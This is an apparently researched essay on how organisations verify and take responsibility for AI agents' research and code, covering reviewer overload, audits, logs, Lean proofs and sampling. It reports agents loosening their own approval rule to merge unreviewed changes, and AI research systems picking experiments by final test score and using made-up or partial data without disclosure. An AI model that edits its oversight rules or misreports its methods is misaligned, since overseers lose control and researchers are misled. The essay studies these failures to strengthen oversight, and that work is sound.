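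The study covers only two papers because the grading took days of expert time. The graders may have been biased, because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Developers have released stronger models since, but a repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, and over many rounds of revision the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance. But both papers were poor, so the experiment cannot show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

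The study shows how much work it takes to check open-ended research well, but not what share of agents' papers are wrong or how many of their faults an ordinary referee would miss in a few hours. It also suggests that the gap could grow even if agents' work remains poor, because experts still have to spend time rejecting it.

### Why the gap differs between fields

Google DeepMind describes a "validation bottleneck" in which agents have made it much easier to propose ideas but not to test them. The company sells AI and wants governments to fund more laboratories, but replication projects support its claim that testing is slow. Testing takes much longer in some fields than in others.

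| Field | A good check | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer verifies a formal proof | Translating the proof into a formal language | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software | Automated tests and human review | Writing the tests, and reviewers' time | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Wet-lab biology | Repeating the experiment | Materials, skilled staff and months of waiting | Effects that depend on one laboratory's conditions |
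| Social science | Repeating the study with new participants | Recruiting enough people | Differences between places and periods |

Mathematicians can check results reliably with less effort than other researchers can, but only once someone has written the proof in a formal language that a computer can verify. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years of work, a panel of twelve referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then spent more than a decade producing a formal proof, which they completed in 2014.

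AI could make this translation much faster, but mathematicians would still have to understand the results. Thang Luong led Google DeepMind's work on Aletheia, a system that writes and checks proofs. He predicts "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. In a February 2026 challenge, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week.

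Software developers can run thousands of tests in minutes, which is one reason AI systems have become so good at programming. But passing the tests doesn't make a program good. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. At He's company, human reviewers were the scarce resource.

In biology, the experiments themselves take time. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, but by 2021, after eight years, it had completed 50, from 23 papers. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to plan a repeat, so it had to ask the original authors for details, and some did not help. Automated laboratories can save labour, but Google DeepMind accepts that they are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster.

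Mo imagines an agent that suggests 10,000 variants of a chemical compound, 1% of which look promising only because of flaws in the data. A laboratory that could test ten a week would need about 19 years to test them all, but it would only have to test the variants it wanted to use.

Social scientists often lack even a clear standard for a correct answer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* points out that many research tasks have no answer key for judging an AI system's output. The 29 teams that studied red cards in football disagreed even though they all had the same data. Collecting new data can resolve some disputes, but it is expensive, and people's behaviour may have changed in the meantime. An agent can analyse an old election survey in hundreds of ways overnight, but nobody can now collect more data from the same voters as they were before they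 voted.

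## When human approval carries responsibility

Organisations usually deal with the verification gap by having a person approve an agent's work before it takes effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 agent systems Pan and colleagues studied in real use relied mainly on people to judge their output.

Suppose the biologist's institute appoints a statistician to approve every analysis an agent produces. He can see the data, the code and the agent's log, and he has the time and training to follow them. He can also reject an analysis without getting into trouble. If he then approves the forty genes, the biologist has someone who can explain why three samples are missing and who will be embarrassed if the reason is bad. If he lacks the time to check the analysis or the freedom to reject it, she can learn much less from his signature, even though it looks the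 same.

Reviewers do turn down work from agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared about 2,000 pull requests from the same open-source projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of those from agents and 53% of those from people. The projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests from each group, so approval was the main obstacle to merging. But approval did not necessarily reflect quality. In one project, maintainers merged a deletion submitted under a person's name, while the same deletion from a bot account got stuck waiting for approval.

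### Whether a person decided at all

A recorded approval may not come from a person. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined the records of his own company, a London start-up that makes software for analysing loans. From 3 October 2026, a change could enter the main code only if someone other than its author had approved it. All 263 changes he counted over the next two weeks complied, but for 71, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and had the agent pass them on, and he had left the others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell who made each decision.

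The agents could also change the rules. On 25 September, one agent tightened the approval rule, and about an hour later another loosened it. The second agent and its helpers then merged nine changes without approval before restoring the rule.

One of the company's engineers lets review agents read the code and draft a review, then checks their findings and decides. The engineer found reviewing most useful when it involved testing a claim against something outside the code. Once, a test failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine, although the automated checks had passed. The engineer also approved two other changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and an agent-run process merged both changes without the fix.

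Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals. This would show that a person approved the work, but not that they understood it.

### The responsibility vacuum

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) separates the authority to make a decision from the capacity to understand it. Someone has authority if the organisation recognises their right to decide. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what went into the decision, what the agent did and how it could go wrong, well enough to take responsibility. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect but nobody had both authority and capacity.

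Their model compares two rates. G is the number of decisions that arrive for approval in a given time, and H is the number that a reviewer can understand in that time. If G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand everything he approves. As G rises above H, he has to hurry. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds τH, approval becomes a formality and the reviewer relies on quick signals, such as a green tick from an automated test. The multiplier τ (tau) sets how far G can exceed H before this happens, and it depends on the reviewer's skill, his tools and the difficulty of the decisions.

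Suppose the statistician works 480 minutes a day and needs 40 minutes to understand one analysis, so H is 12. If he could still do an adequate check in 20 minutes when pressed, τ would be 2 and he would cross the threshold at 24 analyses a day. If agents send him 120 a day, he has four minutes for each. He could instead check 12 properly and approve the other 108 unread, but either way the institute would record 120 approvals. It would need ten statisticians to understand all 120 analyses.

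People have signed off on decisions much faster than this without any AI agents. Stanford Law School cites reports that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied claims in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions. If an analysis takes at least 20 minutes to understand, someone who spends four minutes on it has not understood it. Their assumptions that every decision needs its own approval and that managers put speed before careful checking are easier to dispute. The vacuum does not arise if the institute's statistician may approve 12 analyses and leave the other 108 waiting.

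### Whether more automated checks make matters worse

After a serious error, a company will often add more automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes the vacuum worse. Each new test gives the reviewer another tick to look at, and ticks are quicker to read than code, so a busy reviewer spends more time on ticks and less on the code. Eventually he gets out of the habit of reading code, and H falls even though he works the same hours.

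They measure none of this. Their examples are short code sketches, including one that accepts an agent's report of "tests: pass" as proof that the tests passed. They also assume the threshold exists and argue that they don't need a value for τ. A manager therefore can't use the model to predict whether approval will become a formality at 24 decisions a day or at 240.

Automated checks can also increase H. If the statistician spends 15 of his 40 minutes rerunning code, and software can do this reliably, he needs only 25 minutes per analysis and can understand 19 a day. Software can help identify which decisions need a person, too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

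The company that told its engineers to double their output provides some indirect evidence. Human reviewers there commented less as automated reviews spread, as Romanchuk and Bondar would expect. But the volume of code was also rising, which could by itself explain the lighter reviews. The study by He and colleagues also found that the rate of later fixes stayed flat. More automated checks could improve code while leaving fewer people who understand it, so a company needs to measure both quality and understanding.

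### How people review AI output when they are short of time

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same staff repeated the estimates with advice from an AI system. In both rounds, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

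The advice reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But wrong advice also led people to abandon correct judgements about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a DNA test. They did so in 19 of 280 cases without the limit and 19 with it. The mean error in those cases was larger under the time limit, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it.

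Time pressure may therefore make people's mistakes larger without making them more common, although each condition had only 19 cases. Some people might also have changed their minds after two weeks even if they had received no advice. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task unaided, so they could not measure this.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a task closer to the statistician's. They asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not catch. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but found and fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

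Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not show that spending five more minutes would have helped them catch more defects, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not control how long participants spent, and fixing a defect also takes time. Skill seems to have mattered, since beginners resolved about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers about 57%. People who often used agents did no better than those who seldom did.

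A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When the previous task had failed its checks, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they caught 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern holds, a good agent will be hard to supervise because its reviewers will rarely have a reason to be suspicious.

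*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their answers were not meaningfully more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took more work.

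The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers would check more carefully if they had more to lose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money at stake made people more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake tended to follow wrong advice more often. Higher stakes may lead people to look harder when they can judge the evidence themselves, but to trust the machine as the safer choice when they can't.

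None of these experiments tested someone who approves 120 agent decisions a day for months, and none found a sharp threshold like τ. They support a weaker claim than Romanchuk and Bondar's: even with few decisions and plenty of time, people often approve faulty work and feel sure they have checked it.

### The moral crumple zone

Romanchuk and Bondar think that nobody can properly take responsibility in a responsibility vacuum. In practice, someone usually gets the blame, often the person whose name is on the approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the title term for people who take the blame for automated systems they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry).

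In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but had not been designed to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

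Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within half an hour. Uber, not Vasquez, also controlled how the software and brakes were set up.

The institute's statistician could end up in a similar position. If one of his 120 daily approvals ruins the biologist's year, his manager can point to his signature. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (2026), Hosseini, Murad and Resnik argue that people who could not have checked an agent's results "would not be fully responsible" for its errors. Resnik and Hosseini have also argued, in their work on authorship, that using AI output without reviewing it is reckless.

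These views are compatible if blame depends on what the reviewer could have done. A statistician who had 40 minutes and used four was careless. One who never had more than four, and told his manager so, should not take the blame for a schedule the manager set. It is harder to judge someone who knew he could not check the analyses and approved them anyway without complaining. He could have spoken up, but perhaps only at the risk of losing his job.

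### Limiting what agents produce

The simplest way to ensure that the person with authority to approve work can also understand it is to slow the agents down. If the statistician can understand 12 analyses a day, the institute can limit agents to submitting 12. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that this would work but would give up much of the benefit of having agents.

American cervical cancer screening has had a limit of this kind for decades. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories were rushing technicians through huge numbers of smear tests and missing cancers. Under the federal rules that followed, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must have at least eight hours to do it, which allows just under five minutes per slide. The rules describe the figure as an absolute limit rather than a target, and laboratories must set lower limits for individual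 technicians based on their performance.

Counting slides became more complicated once machines began picking out the suspicious parts. A slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the parts the machine selected, and as one and a half if she then examines the whole slide too. An institute that limited its agents' output would need similar rules, because a 50-step analysis takes longer to check than a short summary.

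In research, arXiv's limit of two papers a month works differently, because it restricts each author regardless of how many moderators are free. Submissions kept rising after it began. The US National Institutes of Health has limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year since 2025, partly because some had used AI to submit dozens. Neither limit guarantees that anyone understands the work that gets through. A laboratory that caps its own agents may also fall behind rivals that do not, whereas the limit on slides applies to every laboratory in the country.

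### Guarantors and outside auditors

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams might appoint an "AI-validation expert" or "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work. They raise the idea briefly at the end of their essay and do not report that anyone has tried it. Some medical journals, including *The BMJ*, already ask for a guarantor who accepts responsibility for a whole study, but that role predates AI agents.

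Appointing a guarantor usefully tells the biologist who is responsible, but it doesn't add time for checking. A guarantor who receives 120 analyses a day has the same four minutes for each that the statistician had. He would also need the power to stop a paper, and enough knowledge of tumours to notice when a technically correct analysis makes no biological sense. Without these, the institute would have appointed someone in advance to take the blame for errors he had little chance of preventing. The role could work well in a small team that runs a few analyses a week.

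Outside auditors could check whether the people who approve work understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors working inside AI companies choose a piece of work and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people may use AI to find and display documents but not to produce answers. Under the proposal, whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain what the team did and why. If nobody can, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until someone understands it.

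The audits would give managers a reason to allow reviewers more time. They would be least useful where failures are rare, because auditors can question only a small sample. Under the proposal, staff who fail an audit would also be protected from disciplinary action, so they would have less reason to bluff. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, which would give auditors the access they need, but this commitment does not include comprehension audits. The proposal has no results from real audits yet.

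Other industries have long examined people in this way. American nuclear regulators, for example, test reactor operators before licensing them. Financial audits show that an outsider's signature can also become a formality. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing and had probably never existed.

### Insurance

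An insurer can pay for an error that nobody understood. Suppose an institute's agents produce 1,000 analyses a year, 2% are seriously wrong, and each serious error costs a client $5,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the insurer will charge somewhat more than that. If the institute halves the error rate, the expected loss falls by $50,000 and the institute can ask for a lower premium.

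The insurer compensates people without understanding any of the analyses, so insurance does not ensure that whoever has the authority to approve an analysis also has the capacity to evaluate it. Insurance may also make the institute less careful, unless the institute has to pay part of each loss. But insurers can demand inspections before they agree to cover a risk. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured.

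Munich Re has sold insurance against underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering similar cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Other insurers are more cautious, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to their liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. Too little claims data is public to tell whether insured systems make fewer errors.

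### What the owner of a batch can answer for

Romanchuk and Bondar's second option is to make one person responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or for the system that makes them. The owner of a batch would decide whether the agent may do this kind of work, how people sample its output and when to stop it, without claiming to have read 120 analyses. She would have enough time to understand those decisions and the authority to make them. Romanchuk and Bondar's third option is to let the system decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability.

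European drug makers already work in a similar way. By law, a "qualified person" must certify each batch of medicine before the company releases it. She can rely on tests of samples and on records of how the factory made the batch, without examining every tablet. This works largely because tablets from the same batch are nearly identical, whereas an agent's analyses may have little in common.

Software companies seem to be moving in this direction without always naming an owner. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day and that its engineers review what a change is meant to do rather than every line. Published results do not yet show whether assigning an owner to each batch of agents' work reduces errors.

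An owner who has audited a random sample of analyses can honestly answer for their error rate. If she finds no errors in about 67 audits, for example, she can say that probably fewer than 4.5% of the analyses are wrong, according to *Counting the Bandages* (2026). She can also answer for how she chose the sample, and promise to investigate complaints and warn other users when she finds a fault. She cannot say that the biologist's forty genes are right, because she has probably never seen them.

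The average may also mislead the biologist. Suppose 900 of 1,000 analyses are routine and 0.5% of them are wrong, while the other 100 involve unusual tissue and 15% of them are wrong. The owner can truthfully report an overall error rate of just under 2%, but if the biologist works on unusual tissue, her own risk is more than seven times as high. An honest owner would report separate rates for different kinds of work, or admit to having audited too few unusual analyses to estimate their error rate.

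Telling reviewers an error rate that is too low can do damage. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true figure was 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, it looked something up in all 40. People may react differently, but an owner who understates the error rate gives them a reason to stop checking.

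Batch ownership leaves a vacuum, as Romanchuk and Bondar define it, around the individual decision, because nobody with authority understood why the agent dropped three of the biologist's samples. But if the owner has promised to have any analysis examined on request, the biologist can ask for a check of hers before she starts her year of experiments. The statistician would have to spend 40 minutes on it, and he might notice that the samples are missing.

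## Records and independent checks

The statistician can find the three missing samples more easily if the institute gives him a full record of the agent's work. That record should show them even if the agent's report doesn't mention them. He could also measure the genes again in fresh tumours, without relying on the agent's account. Records and independent checks can each partly replace the colleague's word that people used to rely on.

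### Finding faults with and without the log

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a record helps. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. So that neither system could rely on memorised answers, they invented a new task, in which a program has to learn the hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a row of coloured shapes. They looked for four faults:

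- Choosing easy tests: the system picks the datasets on which it is easiest to score well.
- Data leakage: the system trains on data meant for the final test.
- Misusing measures: the system reports only the measure of success that flatters its method.
- Selecting after the fact: the system runs several experiments and reports the one that did best on the final test.

When Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to choose four of 20 datasets, the datasets' difficulty mostly didn't affect its choice. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it was given the best previous scores, with 47% of its choices coming from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without the scores.

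Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 trained on test data. They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that had not trained on them should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported scores of 100%. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers did not always disclose this. Neither system seemed to choose flattering measures on purpose, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

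Selecting experiments after seeing their test scores was a clearer problem. Each system has a step that picks the most promising of several experiments. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments, then reversed their final test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the change but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory picked it 1% of the time before and 10% afterwards. Researchers are supposed to use the final test only once, after they have made their choice. Choosing by the test score inflates the result, just like running 20 analyses and reporting the best one.

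Luo and colleagues then asked an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that fault.

| What the auditor saw | Faulty projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| The paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

The auditor performed at about chance when it had only the paper, and much better when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both with every paper an AI system produces. Because the auditor was an AI model, the experiment does not show how much logs and code would help a human referee, who would need much more time to read a log than a paper.

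### Automatic logging

Mo wants research software to log an agent's work as it happens. If an agent tries 10,000 settings overnight without a log, nobody can reconstruct its work the next morning. The software would save every prompt, output and decision, along with the exact version of the model, its settings and the time. It would also save the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different days.

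Mo's log would be more useful than a plain transcript because the software would label each step by its stage, such as data collection or analysis. A statistician could then go straight to the steps where the agent cleaned the data. The software would also link each conclusion to the analyses and data behind it. If the hospital that supplied the biologist's tumours found it had mislabelled two, the software could flag every result that depended on those two.

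Machine-learning engineers already use tools such as MLflow to record their experiments automatically. But Mo points out that these tools suit product development better than scientific review, and that no major journal requires authors to submit such logs. She also admits that logging has drawbacks. Logs take up storage and may contain private information about patients, and smaller laboratories may struggle to pay for the system. Researchers may also avoid speculative ideas if they expect others to examine every false start.

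Since 1997, American rules have required drug companies to keep similar records, with time-stamped audit trails showing who created, changed or deleted an electronic record. In the 2010s, government inspectors caught several manufacturers repeating failed quality tests until a drug passed, then reporting only the passing result. This is the same fault as selecting after the fact, and the inspectors could prove it where the software had kept the earlier results.

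An agent must not be able to edit its own log. At Manji's company, agents loosened the rule meant to control them, and an agent with similar access to its log could delete an embarrassing analysis. The laboratory can prevent this by keeping the log on a separate system where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

Mo describes observable workflows as "the technical substitute for social accountability". They replace part of that accountability, because a good log lets people find out what happened without relying on anyone's honesty. But an agent has no reason to fear what people will find in its log, so the log protects the biologist only if somebody reads it.

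### Symposium

Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, proposes a shared record for a laboratory or company whose researchers use many different agents. He models it on scientific publishing and provides working software. The record grows in four steps:

1. A member of the community, usually an agent, publishes a piece of work, such as a dataset, an analysis or an argument. Each piece has a unique name, a date and a named publisher.
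2. The publisher marks which parts it offers as evidence. Plans and messages can never count as evidence, and software can reject an argument that cites them as such.
3. Anyone who publishes an argument must state the main claim, the conditions under which it holds, the evidence and the reasoning. They must label any claim they have simply assumed.
4. Nobody may alter a piece after publication. To correct a mistake, the member publishes a new piece that names the old one and explains the change. The old one stays in the record, so readers can still see what others relied on at the time.

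Suppose the biologist's agent had published its list of forty genes in this way. She could start with the claim that one gene responds to the drug and follow its citation to a row in a table of results. She could then trace the table back to the analysis that produced it, and to the raw data. If the raw data covered 60 samples and the analysis only 57, she would know to ask the statistician about the three missing samples.

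Every argument must also state its purpose. An agent might judge the evidence for a gene good enough to justify a cheap experiment. If the argument states that purpose, a doctor who finds it later can see that nobody had tested the claim thoroughly enough to base a patient's treatment on it. The agent can also state in advance what result would count against its claim, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

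Pratt acknowledges that the software can enforce little. It can require an agent to give a reason for an assumption, but "because I say so" would pass. The rule that members should replace only their own work is a convention, not a requirement. Symposium also contains only what its members choose to publish. An agent could run 20 analyses and publish one, so a laboratory would need Mo's automatic log as well. Pratt illustrates the system with invented data about cancer cells and has not yet shown that it helps researchers find more errors.

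### What a log cannot show

If a technician swaps two tubes before the biologist uploads her data, even a perfect log of the agent's analysis will not show the mistake. The log also may not show why the agent made a choice, such as whether the biologist's email about a favourite gene influenced the analysis.

Some choices are also hard to judge even with a full explanation. Suppose the log shows that the agent dropped the three samples because their readings were far from the rest. The readings could be measurement errors, or the samples could come from tumours that respond unusually to the drug. A statistician who knows nothing about tumours may not be able to tell which.

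Everything in the log comes from one run of one system on one set of data, so the log is not independent evidence for the result. Some checks avoid this limitation because their outcome does not depend on how the agent reached its result.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians have the best check of this kind. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Lean's checker, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and programmers have written independent versions to recheck its work. If the kernel accepts a proof, it makes no difference whether a professor or an AI system wrote it.

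In a Lean proof, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing step, so readers search for it first. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of its Astra model, which also wrote a Lean proof of each. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", so Lean had checked every step.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, by Lean's standard conventions, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, the numbers used for counting. Someone could therefore prove in Lean that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

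A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. A reader therefore has to examine the definitions and assumptions, and make sure the author has not added the desired result as an axiom. This usually takes far less time than checking the proof, but in an advanced field only a few people may be able to do it.

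The Lean proof may also differ from the proof in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, and a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model found the solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

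A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two line by line. At one point, the written proof relies on an earlier publication that the Lean proof doesn't use. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a reader who gets stuck on a step in the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

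### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

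For a result with a Lean proof, mathematicians need to check the formal statement and decide whether the result is new and interesting. For a result without one, they also need to check every step of the argument. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that it is hard to tell whether a research-level proof is correct without expert review.

Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI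 said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the true error rate because experts had hardly begun reading.

The number of problems the model attempted also matters. A Lean proof of the right statement is equally good however many other problems the model failed to solve. But if the model failed on 3,000 problems, and 2% of those failures looked convincing enough to publish, the collection would include 60 convincing but wrong papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which would help readers estimate this risk.

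Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take a long time to accept the results. Michael Douglas of Harvard was more enthusiastic and said the release marked the start of a new era.

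Several mathematicians complained about the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If a proof has no Lean version and experts cannot follow it, in practice nobody can check it. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. Mathematicians could then have started with the results most likely to be right, which would have spared them some work.

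On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that the company has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and first wants to be convinced that it is correct. A proof is supposed to let other mathematicians check a result for themselves, but until the committee releases this one, they can only take OpenAI's word for it.

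### Repeating the work

The biologist has no equivalent of Lean, but she can have the work repeated in several ways. Someone could rerun the agent's code on the same files. This would reveal a mistake in copying the results, but the code would drop the same three samples again. A second statistician who started from the raw data might keep those samples, but his analysis would still be wrong if a technician had swapped the tubes. The best check is to treat fresh tumours with the drug and measure the genes by another method, because the new experiment would share few of the original's possible errors.

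The statistician could get some of this benefit more cheaply by setting aside a third of her samples before giving the rest to the agent. When the agent returned its list, she could check whether the same genes responded in the samples she had set aside. The agent must have no access to these samples, because it might otherwise choose genes to fit them. The test would not catch a fault that affected all the samples equally, such as a contaminated batch of the drug.

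Experiments can reveal errors that don't show up in a model's own confidence scores. Mo cites a 2025 study that compared predictions by AlphaFold3, a successor to AlphaFold2, with experimental structures of 74 proteins from a family that many medicines act on. The predicted overall shape of the protein was usually right, but the predicted position of the molecule that binds to it, which is what drug designers most need to know, was often wrong.

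Laboratory tests are slow, so someone has to choose which predictions to test and who will test them. Google DeepMind has set up its own laboratory in the Francis Crick Institute in London and is also paying independent scientists to test hypotheses from its agents. The independent tests should be more convincing, especially if the scientists are free to publish failures.

### Checking a random sample

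Mo's example of 10,000 chemical compounds shows how much people can learn by checking a few of them. She supposes that 1% are faulty. A random sample of 300 would include three faulty compounds on average. The chance that all 300 are sound is about 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the sample would include at least one faulty compound about 95% of the time.

Checking 300 compounds at 40 minutes each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, while checking all 10,000 would take more than three years. If the inspectors find no faults in the sample, and would recognise any they saw, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the compounds are faulty. More generally, after n checks without a fault, the upper limit on the faulty share is roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

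Finding no errors in a sample does not show that any particular unchecked compound is sound. If the error rate were just under 1%, nearly 100 faulty compounds could remain among the other 9,700, so a chemist who wants to spend a year on one compound still needs to have it checked.

Small samples give much weaker assurance. Suppose the biologist tests five of her forty genes at random and all five respond to the drug. If 17 of the forty did not respond to it, she would still have about a 5% chance of getting this result. She can rule out that most of the list is wrong, but a third of it could still be wrong.

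Sampling also helps only if inspectors recognise a fault when they see it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people found and fixed 39% of the hidden defects. Inspectors who did no better would have about a 69% chance of noticing a fault in the sample of 300. If they noticed none, the true error rate could be as high as 2.5% rather than 1%. If none of them knew how to recognise the flaw, they would miss it even if they checked all 10,000.

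A laboratory can measure how well its inspectors catch errors by secretly adding results it knows are wrong. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by showing them X-ray images of bags that contain fictitious weapons. The errors have to be realistic, because inspectors who catch an obvious error may still miss a subtle one.

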